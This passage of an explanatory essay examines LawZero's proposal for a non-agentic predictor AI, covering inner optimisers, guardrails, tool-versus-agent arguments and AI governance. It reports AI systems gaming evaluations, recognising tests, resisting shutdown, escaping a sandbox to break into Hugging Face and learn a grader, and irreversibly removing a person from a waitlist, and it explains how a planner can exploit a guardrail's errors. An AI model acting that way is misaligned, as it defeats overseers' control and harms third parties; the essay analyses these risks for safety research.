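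The second part of the reply works when the system predicts the criminal's crimes. It works less well against Christiano's beings, who would gain by making the system predict that a harmful plan was safe. The safety theorem would not rule this out, because its standard is the posterior.

Neural networks favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well, though they don't use the universal prior. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano describes this preference as implicitly using a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse, and he considers it an alignment problem. A training method that happens to favour a bad explanation is enough to cause the problem, without any beings in other universes.

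### Why LawZero expects dangerous predictors to be rare

LawZero gives the same answer to all these worries. A predictor's errors have to form a particular pattern to cause a complicated harm, whether they come from an inner optimiser, a strange hypothesis or ordinary inaccuracy. Loss measures how far a predictor is from the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues argue that few predictors at any given level of loss make errors in that pattern.

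The argument represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The arrow's length is the total error, and its direction shows which questions the predictor gets wrong. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of about the same length. A predictor can cause the harm only if its arrow extends unusually far along the few dimensions that matter for that harm.

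Suppose there are *d* = 1,000 questions and 10 of them matter. If the direction is random, those 10 account on average for *r* = 1% of the arrow's squared length. Suppose a dangerous predictor needs *v* = 20%. The paper's bound for this simple case is

chance ≤ exp[−(*d*/2)(*v* ln(*v*/*r*) + (1−*v*) ln((1−*v*)/(1−*r*)))]

With these numbers, that is e⁻²¹⁴, or about 10⁻⁹³. A real predictor could answer far more than 1,000 questions, which could make the chance even smaller.

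The full bound includes corrections that raise the estimate, because there may be many harmful patterns, random networks may not point evenly in all directions, and training may favour the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can fall sharply if harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where a network can change a great deal with little effect on its loss. If that reduced the exponent from 214 to 10 and there were 1,000 harmful patterns, the bound would rise to 1,000 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 5%, before the other corrections.

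LawZero tries to prevent this by requiring training to include enough questions about the specified harm, so that errors on them increase the loss. The starting point may also help, because a new network can start with probabilities near 50%, whereas a dangerous one has to assign very low probabilities to serious risks.

### Whether a trained network resembles a random one

The geometric argument is least convincing for inner optimisers, because a goal would automatically line up errors that otherwise have to line up by chance. In LawZero's chatbot example, a guardrail has to make 10,000 wrong approvals. If each has an independent 1% chance, it adds about 6.6 bits of improbability, for a total of about 66,000 bits. But a network that already searches for good answers might make all 10,000 because of a single change to its objective. Very roughly one such network in a billion would have that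 change if it took 30 bits to specify, and about one in a thousand would if it took 10.

Nobody knows the real figure. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to be accurate elsewhere and give coherent explanations, and that its wrong approvals would increase its loss. They also note that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which rules out some long-term schemes. But a shared objective could still coordinate its answers.

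The share of dangerous networks among accurate networks drawn at random may also differ from the share among trained ones. Training reaches low loss through a series of small improvements, which might tend to produce a kind of network that is unusual among equally accurate ones. Nobody has observed a population of accurate random networks, because nobody gets an accurate predictor by drawing networks at random.

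Gradual training could be safer or more dangerous than a random draw. It may miss an inner search that helps only when nearly complete, but it could keep strengthening one that helps a little from the start. Consequence invariance removes any direct reward for steering the world, but it doesn't determine which would happen. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally established rarity for specific scenarios.

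Researchers could test the assumption on small networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the network moves among settings that fit the data well. Researchers could then choose a harmless behavior to stand in for a dangerous one, such as always underestimating the toxicity of one supplier's compounds, and count how often it appears.

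If the pattern appeared in 2 of 10,000 networks sampled this way and in 60 of 10,000 ordinarily trained networks with the same loss, ordinary training would have made it about 30 times as common. Ratios near one for many different patterns, including those a simple goal would produce, would be good evidence for LawZero's view.

However, counting could not confirm the tiny probabilities that LawZero hopes for. If 3,000 networks were all harmless, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in a trillion would take about three trillion networks, so researchers would have to combine the counts with a theory of why the rate was low.

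Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks to have room for more complicated procedures, so small networks are also the least likely to contain an inner optimiser. Testing at full scale would require a model as large as the leading companies'. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says such a model would cost billions and that LawZero has raised about $35 million.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

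Models trained with reinforcement learning behave in ways nobody asked for. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Evaluation awareness is an ability, not a goal, but a model would need that ability in order to behave well only when someone was checking.

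In June 2026, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. A 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that some leading language models resisted shutdown when they had not finished a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

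These cases are good reasons to worry about current agents, but they don't refute the proposal for non-agentic AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its outputs achieve, which LawZero forbids. If anything, the cases support Bengio's view that such rewards are a mistake.

They are also weaker evidence of inner optimisers than they may seem. A model that cheats on a task may be pursuing the score its training rewarded, by a method its developers didn't expect. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of outer alignment, a gap between what the developers wanted and what they rewarded. An inner optimiser with the wrong objective would be a failure of inner alignment, a gap between the reward and what the network pursues. Either failure could lead a model to resist shutdown, but the model could also be imitating a human character who wants to finish the job.

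### Evidence from prediction alone

Models trained only to predict are a better test of the proposal, but there is little evidence about them. In the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, the post-trained model favoured one result and the base model typically didn't, so the preference probably came from post-training. But the experiment tested for only one preference, and a base model without it could still have others.

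Researchers could in principle determine whether a network contains an inner optimiser by looking inside it, since an inner optimiser is defined by how it works. Hubinger and colleagues doubted in 2019 that anyone could do this reliably, because researchers could interpret networks only to a limited extent and had no precise general definition of an optimiser. They cite work by Andrychowicz and colleagues in which a network trained to optimise learned an optimisation algorithm. This shows that networks can learn to search, but not whether they would do so when trained only to predict text.

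Later interpretability work, such as the study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, has found something closer to a character than a search process. But GPT-4o had a lot of further training after it was trained to predict text, so this is weak evidence about a model trained only to predict.

Goal-directedness is hard to measure from behaviour. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward that would best explain what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can assign a goal to anything, even assigning a bottle cap the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. An inferred goal is informative only if it is simple and correctly predicts what the system will do in new situations. In the maze with red doors, one could test the prediction by painting a door blue.

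A similar test for a predictor would keep the evidence the same and change only what depends on the answer. For example, researchers could ask how strongly a compound binds to a protein, and say in one version that a regulator will act on the answer and in another that nobody will read it. The binding strength is the same in both cases, so the estimate should be too. If the estimate consistently shifted towards approval in the regulator version, that would be evidence that the predictor had a stake in the outcome. But the researchers have to guess which outcomes the predictor might favour, and a predictor that recognised the test could answer both versions honestly.

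Results from ordinary base models would also be hard to apply to the Scientist AI. Base models learn directly from human text, so a goal found in one might come from imitation, which LawZero's contextualized data is supposed to prevent. Finding no goals in a base model would be encouraging, but LawZero's Predictor would have a different training objective and would have to reason about its own effects on the world.

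## Whether invention needs general knowledge and goal-directed search

A predictor without goals would be much less useful if it couldn't invent anything. People who doubt that it could invent things usually have two claims in mind. One is that invention needs broad knowledge, because a discovery in one field often depends on knowledge from another. The other is that invention needs a search towards a goal, because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. Either claim could be true without the other, since broad knowledge and search can occur separately. A chess engine searches very well but has no knowledge outside chess, while a predictor with broad knowledge could answer immediately without comparing alternatives.

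It also matters what a system searches through, because the argument from planning is about plans that affect people, not proofs or computer programs.

### Deutsch's claim that creativity can't have a fixed goal

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the stronger claim in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that a creative mind must be free to reject any goal someone gives it.

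He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them. Updating probabilities is only a way to choose among existing guesses, so new ones have to come from somewhere else. This matters for LawZero because the Predictor can't evaluate a good explanation until something has thought of it, and much of that is the Explainer's job.

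Deutsch contrasts creative thought with chess engines. Since 1948, programmers have improved engines by making them search ever more narrowly for moves likely to lead to checkmate. A creative player could instead aim for the most interesting position, or stop playing and invent a new game. He thinks people also revise their objectives as they work. In an interview for Sana's podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, he gives the example of a gardener who figures out what the garden should be while working on it.

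If Deutsch is right, nobody can build a truly creative machine by defining a test and training the machine to pass it. He thinks a machine that could create new explanations in every field would be a person, and he compares making one to raising a child. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky, who fears a machine that pursues a fixed goal with great ingenuity. Deutsch expects a mind that can't question its goal to be worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

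It is hard to say what evidence would settle this, but Deutsch has accepted one test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He also says in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other knowledge, so mathematics is a fair place to test his claim. It is also where AI has made the most discoveries that a computer can check.

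### Specialists and general models in mathematics

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof combines a language model with the search method of a program that had mastered chess and Go. A version of Gemini, the company's general model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each one. Training reinforced the language model with every valid proof, which helped it solve harder problems.

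A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, does only geometry. Its language model suggests extra points or lines to draw, and a separate logic program works out what follows from them. On one Olympiad problem, it added a single point that created the similar triangles needed for the proof, and it finished within 19 seconds.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading competition for school-age mathematicians. In 2024 the two systems together solved four of its six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

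General models did better a year later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Gemini solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points. It read the questions in ordinary language and finished within the human time limit. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* notes that an OpenAI model also reached gold level.

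This seems to show that breadth helps, but breadth wasn't the only difference. The problems were different, and Google DeepMind had another year to improve its methods. It also gave Gemini extra reinforcement learning on mathematics, a collection of good solutions and some tips for Olympiad problems. AlphaProof also wasn't a pure specialist, since it started from a pre-trained language model and relied on Gemini to prepare its problems.

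AlphaGeometry 2 is a better example of a specialist, because Google DeepMind trained its language model from scratch on artificial data. Before the 2024 competition, it could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, so a system can excel at hard geometry without broad knowledge. But the most successful system in 2025 was a general model with specialised training, which shows that specialists don't always do best.

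### Open problems and unchecked proofs

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so they test ingenuity more than discovery. The same is true of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Unsolved problems are a better test of invention.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and over 600 were still open in August 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes problem 728 as the first of these that an AI system solved autonomously without an earlier solution in the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, produced an informal argument, and Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. People ran both systems and passed the argument from one to the other, so "autonomously" applies to the mathematics more than to the whole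 project.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a more systematic test. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 open ones that he considered difficult and important. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total. All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

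These scores may understate what the models could discover, because the models also had to write each proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the original proof could cite.

The restrictions on the models matter for safety. The models could run code and delegate work but had no internet access. Epoch AI gave them mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, and checked their proofs in a separate container. That separation is useful because agents can cheat, as the theorem-proving agents did by exploiting a bug in their checker. Astra made its discoveries without needing to affect anything outside the experiment.

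In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many through this release. That is a large increase in two months, but mathematicians still have a lot to check, and OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Even when a Lean proof is valid, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point when OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, none of which had been peer reviewed. Another reason for caution was that an OpenAI executive had mistakenly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems.

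Some of the discoveries suggest that broad knowledge helps. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. But this breadth was within mathematics, and a system trained on all of mathematics and nothing else would still be narrow. Researchers could test whether knowledge of history or people also helps by training two models of the same size, one on mathematics alone and one on all subjects, and comparing them on open problems.

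Mathematics therefore gives strong evidence that invention doesn't require a search through real-world actions. It gives weaker evidence that invention doesn't require general knowledge, because most of the models that solved the hardest problems were general ones.

Astra's results also count against the strongest version of Deutsch's claim. He said developers would have to abandon testable objectives, but Astra had that kind of objective, to prove or disprove a fixed statement, and it still found a counterexample to one conjecture and proved others. A system working on a proof can try an intermediate result and drop it, so it can revise its smaller objectives without rejecting the main one.

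Deutsch could reply that people did the most creative part, since Erdős posed the problems and Bloom selected them. That seems fair, but it still leaves a great deal for a limited system to do, and supporters of tool AI would be happy with machines that solved problems people had chosen.

### AlphaEvolve and the design of algorithms

People and machines can divide the work of designing algorithms in the same way. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. People define a test that scores programs automatically. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, the test scores the results, and the search continues from promising candidates. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaEvolve among systems that work on automatically verifiable tasks.

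Matrix multiplication is a good example of a task with a clear score. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven. Applying his method repeatedly saves a further eighth of the multiplications each time the number of rows and columns doubles. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, which take ten doublings, the number falls to (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, of what the ordinary method uses.

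Genewein and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and improvements to chip circuits. A scoring test for matrix-multiplication programs could reject any that give a wrong answer, then favour those that use the fewest multiplications. The search wouldn't need information about whether or why anyone wants to multiply matrices.

But the scoring test has to be good. If it used only small whole numbers, a program could get a high score with a shortcut that failed on larger ones. People can fix this for matrices by testing more cases or asking for a proof. Software that affects people is harder to test, because the programmer may not know which effects to measure.

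A narrow search can also produce a system that is less narrow. Kirgis and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, which builds a collection of coding agents that modify their own code and uses their scores on programming tests to decide which to keep. It searches only over programs, but those programs are agents that could act in other domains.

A system can invent useful algorithms without searching through real-world actions, as long as people can write a good test for them. AlphaEvolve gets its ideas from a language model with general knowledge, so it doesn't show that invention is possible without such knowledge. A model trained only on code and mathematics might do just as well, but AlphaEvolve's results can't show whether it would.

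### What biology adds

AlphaFold is still the clearest success in biology by a system that neither has broad knowledge nor searches through possible actions, though it doesn't invent treatments. Narrow medical software has had other successes. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) cites a trial in which AI detection software contributed to a 12% reduction in cancers that appeared between screenings.

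General models have been useful in a different way. Demsas describes a man who used ChatGPT while seeking a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. ChatGPT helped him find the right people, machines and techniques, but it didn't make the vaccine. The drug company Novo Nordisk has used Claude to reduce the paperwork for clinical trials. Breadth helps with such work because it involves many subjects and a lot of writing. But neither example shows that a general model is better than a specialist at finding a new drug.

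Demsas's colleague Kelsey Piper doubts that language models will do as well on cancer as they have elsewhere, because they are good at tasks with verifiable answers and many tasks in cancer research lack such answers. Checking results also takes longer in biology. A computer can check many proofs in a day, but an experiment on living cells may take weeks and a drug trial may take years. If a laboratory could test 1,000 compounds a week, it would need about 19 years to test a million. Biologists therefore can't copy AlphaEvolve's method of trying huge numbers of candidates unless they have a simulation good enough to replace most of the experiments.

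This makes accurate prediction especially valuable in biology, which favors LawZero's approach and specialized systems like AlphaFold. It is also a reason to want broad knowledge, since a drug can fail for many reasons, although a chain of specialized systems like Drexler's could supply much of that breadth.

The most prominent recent claim of discovery by a general model is hard to evaluate. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but it had the group's findings to work from. A fair test would give the same model only what was public before the group shared its work, and check whether it reached the same conclusion.

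Biology therefore offers good evidence that narrow AI systems can predict well, but much less evidence about whether they can invent. None of these cases shows an AI system, broad or narrow, taking a new medicine from the first idea to patients.

### Research without an automatic test

Answers to many research questions can't be scored simply. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle such questions in AI research. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and extra money for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

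The agents did the engineering well, although nearly all of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' main problem was poor judgment. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

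The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by making their claims more modest instead of redesigning the research. In Popper's terms, they had conjectures and criticism but didn't use the criticism to find better conjectures.

The agents were worst at deciding what was worth pursuing, which Deutsch might take as support. But they were free to change direction, and when they did, it was usually for the worse. A researcher therefore needs both the freedom to abandon an objective and the judgment to know when to persist.

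The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same problems, but they have not yet tested newer models. Elsewhere, an AI-written paper has passed peer review. One of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

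Agents have beaten human experts on AI research tasks that had a clear number to improve, such as making a small language model train faster. The agents given the NeurIPS questions had broad knowledge, tools and a goal, so their trouble probably came from having no such number to improve. Having all three therefore doesn't guarantee good open-ended research, but we can't tell from these two cases whether a system without any of them could do better.

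In the meantime, people could choose the questions and judge the results while AI does the engineering, which would suit tool AI. But this may not last. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could improve agents quickly if AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research. They can't tell yet whether the reviewers can, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might reject everything. Training agents on such reviews would reward them for impressing a judge, which is the sort of training LawZero wants to avoid.

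### Why a general agent needs a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This world model is a set of probabilities for what happens next after each action in each situation.

The proof relies on asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a laboratory robot can press a button that sometimes produces a usable sample. An observer offers it two goals for the next 100 presses, at most 30 usable samples or more than 30, and the robot has to commit to one. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. The observer can change the number 30 until the robot's choice switches, and so estimate how often the button works without looking inside the robot.

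Let *P* be the true probability of some result and *P̂* the estimate recovered from the agent. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose a result has a 50% probability and an agent does at least 90% as well as possible. The estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth with goals of up to 101 steps, and within about 0.75 points with goals of up to 10,001 steps. An agent that can complete longer projects must therefore have a more accurate model.

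The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can make perfect choices without those choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The researchers also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model from it. The original proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which no real scientist can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information.

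The theorem supports part of the claim about breadth, since an agent that could carry out almost any real-world project would need to know a lot about the world. But an agent that only plays Go needs only a model of Go, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a specialist must become general.

The result from Richens and colleagues also doesn't show that a system with a good world model must be an agent. A weather model can predict a storm accurately without trying to cause or prevent one. Richens and colleagues describe the passive oracles in some safety proposals as essentially world models. To get an agent, someone has to combine the model with a goal and a way of choosing actions.

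Using a predictive model for planning may not take much extra work. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good ways of achieving any well-defined objective, with no further training on the task. A model that a chemist uses to predict how reactions will turn out could therefore also help a planning program choose which reaction to run.

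## Whether limited systems will stay limited

The planning program that turns a predictive model into an agent can be very short. Suppose a hospital has a predictor that only answers questions, and somebody wants a result X, such as a server that intruders can't break into. This program would pursue X:

```
history = empty list
repeat until X is achieved:
    for each action the program could take next:
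        score = predictor("How likely is X after this action?", action, history)
    best = the action with the highest score
    result = perform(best)
    add best and result to history
```

Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that a patch will secure the server, and no other action scores higher. The program installs the patch, and the server crashes. The history now includes the crash, and the predictor gives the highest chance of success to restoring the old version and trying another patch, so the program does that next. It continues until the server is secure or somebody stops it.

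The loop adds a goal, a rule for choosing actions, a way to carry them out and a memory of the results, and leaves the predictor unchanged. An honest predictor gives the same answer to the same question whether a person or a program will use it, and it has no preference for X. If someone replaced X with its opposite, the program would use the same predictor to pursue that instead. But the predictor and the program together are an agent, so the argument from planning applies to them. The program would lock out the hospital's administrators if doing so raised the chance of X from 90% to 91%.

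Training the predictor to favour answers that had led to success would change it, because that would be reinforcement learning. Even without such training, testing how a model answers questions may be a poor guide to how it behaves as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model inside a scaffold receives much longer and more complicated input than in a questionnaire, though the paper calls its evidence preliminary.

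The predictor could even suggest the loop. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* notes that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the user has, including the AI. A tool asked for the best plan might therefore recommend putting itself in charge.

### LawZero's plan to check each action

Bengio wants to build an agent this way deliberately. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he had focused too much on systems without goals when the world is demanding agents. LawZero would first sell or give companies a guardrail for their existing agents, then build an agent from its own Predictor. The scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

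Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the checks on an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Ordinary code compares the estimates with limits that people have set, and can allow the patch, request a different plan or refer the decision to a person. Suppose one patch has a 95% chance of working and a 4% chance of interrupting the hospital's services, while another has a 90% chance of working and a 0.1% chance of interrupting them. The simple loop would install the first, but the checked version would install the second if the limit on the chance of an interruption were 1%.

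However, a planner that searches widely may find the guardrail's mistakes. If it considers 10,000 harmful plans that would achieve the goal, and the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000, ten harmful plans will get through. If one of those works better than the safe plans, the planner will choose it. Bengio recognises this problem and proposes using the same network for planning and for the guardrail. LawZero would train the network so that the planning doesn't exploit areas where the guardrail is uncertain, and the system would reject actions whose risk it couldn't estimate reliably.

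This should help with uncertain judgments, but it wouldn't catch a confident mistake, which the planner and the guardrail might now share. Bengio expects his mathematical argument to extend to agents, though the published theorem doesn't cover them. He accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail, so he wants international agreements as well as a technical solution.

### Gwern's argument that agents will win

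Most people who turn a predictor into an agent by running it in a loop would do it because agents are more useful. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more intelligent than tools and beat them commercially.

Gwern was replying to Karnofsky, who thought a tool and an agent differed only in the last step, when the tool displays its answer and the agent acts on it. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could choose the tool version, but it also means they could easily choose the agent version.

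The commercial half of the argument is that the incentive to remove people grows as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to write some code and a programmer takes another 50 to check it. Removing the programmer makes the job twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 55 minutes with the programmer and 5 without, so removing the programmer makes it 11 times as fast.

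People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which each player uses a chess program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

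This half of the argument is weaker where people aren't the main source of delay. If human decisions took up ten weeks of a ten-year drug programme, automating them would save about 2% of the time. Gwern also acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

The other half of the argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and experiments. Suppose a chemist is looking for the lowest toxic dose of a compound among 1,024 possible answers, and each test reliably shows whether a dose is toxic. If the chemist had to choose every test in advance, being sure of the answer would take 1,023 tests. Choosing each dose after seeing the last result would take only ten, because each test could rule out half the remaining possibilities.

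Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent can learn when not to act, which is a lot to assume of a system that people are trying to keep safe.

The example also shows that some of these gains require little agency. A few lines of code could choose the doses without any goal beyond finding the toxic one, and a person could approve each test. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a computation, such as which parts of an input to focus on. They support letting a system direct its own calculations, but they don't show that it needs access to bank accounts or the internet.

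### What companies have done since

The industry has mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that developers are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Coding agents are the most obvious result.

The record is more mixed on the claim that powerful AI has to direct its own learning. Language models acquired much of their knowledge from fixed collections of text that they didn't choose, which counts against the claim. But developers then added reinforcement learning, the sort of training Gwern favoured, to make the models better at solving problems and using tools.

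Businesses are adopting agents too, though unevenly. McKinsey's survey report *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were moving from experimenting with agents to scaling up their use much faster than smaller companies. But scaling up was still uncommon in any one part of the business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, across companies of all sizes, 12% were scaling up agents in information technology, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

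Only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it can't show whether agents are more profitable than tools. Still, it suggests that companies are expanding their use of agents without waiting for clear evidence that AI raises profits.

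Agents have also caused problems by exceeding their permissions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet but let them install software through a package service. Lu and Bengio describe how the agents exploited a flaw in that service to get online, then broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. In a smaller case, an Australian man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the list and couldn't undo it.

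Companies responded by slowing down for a while. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent evaded an internet filter during training in September, the company announced a broader pause covering tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

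These pauses show that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But they came after agents had broken through their limits, and OpenAI planned to resume training once it had better safeguards. Neither company proposed replacing its agents with oracles. Gwern seems to have been right about what companies would want to build, though the argument that agents are necessarily more intelligent is weaker.

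### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that research on safe oracles would be useful even if competition pushed everyone towards agents. He assumed that researchers could make oracles safe and asked whether people could then agree to go no further.

His main point was that every safe design would face competition from a more powerful and less safe one. A cautious agent would achieve less than a reckless one, so people would eventually have to agree on a stopping point. He thought oracles would be a good place to stop because they could already provide most of the benefits, including advice on how to build better oracles or safe agents.

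He also thought the agreement would be easier to enforce. A rogue employee could turn a cautious agent into a dangerous one by deleting the code that makes it ask for permission, whereas an oracle would first need a way to act. Inspectors could also check a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." It would be much harder to define how cautious an agent has to be.

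The rule is less simple than it looks, because a program could read the pixels and carry out the advice, or an employee could follow every instruction without thinking about it. Byrnes conceded that the technical barrier was "probably not that high", and the short program at the start of this section supports that view. An oracle that users can reach only through a company's servers has more protection than one they can download, because the company can look for signs of automated use and block it. Byrnes added in 2022 that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but his argument that a stopping point is needed still seems right.

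*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, raises a different worry about promoting tools while restricting agents. Tools would keep getting better at planning, so once somebody built an agent, it could be very capable immediately. The post suggests it might be safer to speed up the development of agents and slow down the development of tools that plan. This follows only if the restriction on agents is likely to fail. Speeding up the development of agents that developers can't yet control, merely to avoid a sudden improvement later, would also be reckless.

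### Liability, computing limits and a halt

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes making it expensive to develop systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from this rule. He would also cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and enforce the cap partly through security features in the chips.

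Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a system earns $10 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, so society would be much worse off if the system ran. But a company worth $500 billion can't pay more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion a year, and it would still profit from running the system. This is a good reason to combine liability with limits that apply before anything goes wrong.

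Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a much stricter approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts AI training runs according to how many arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
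|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

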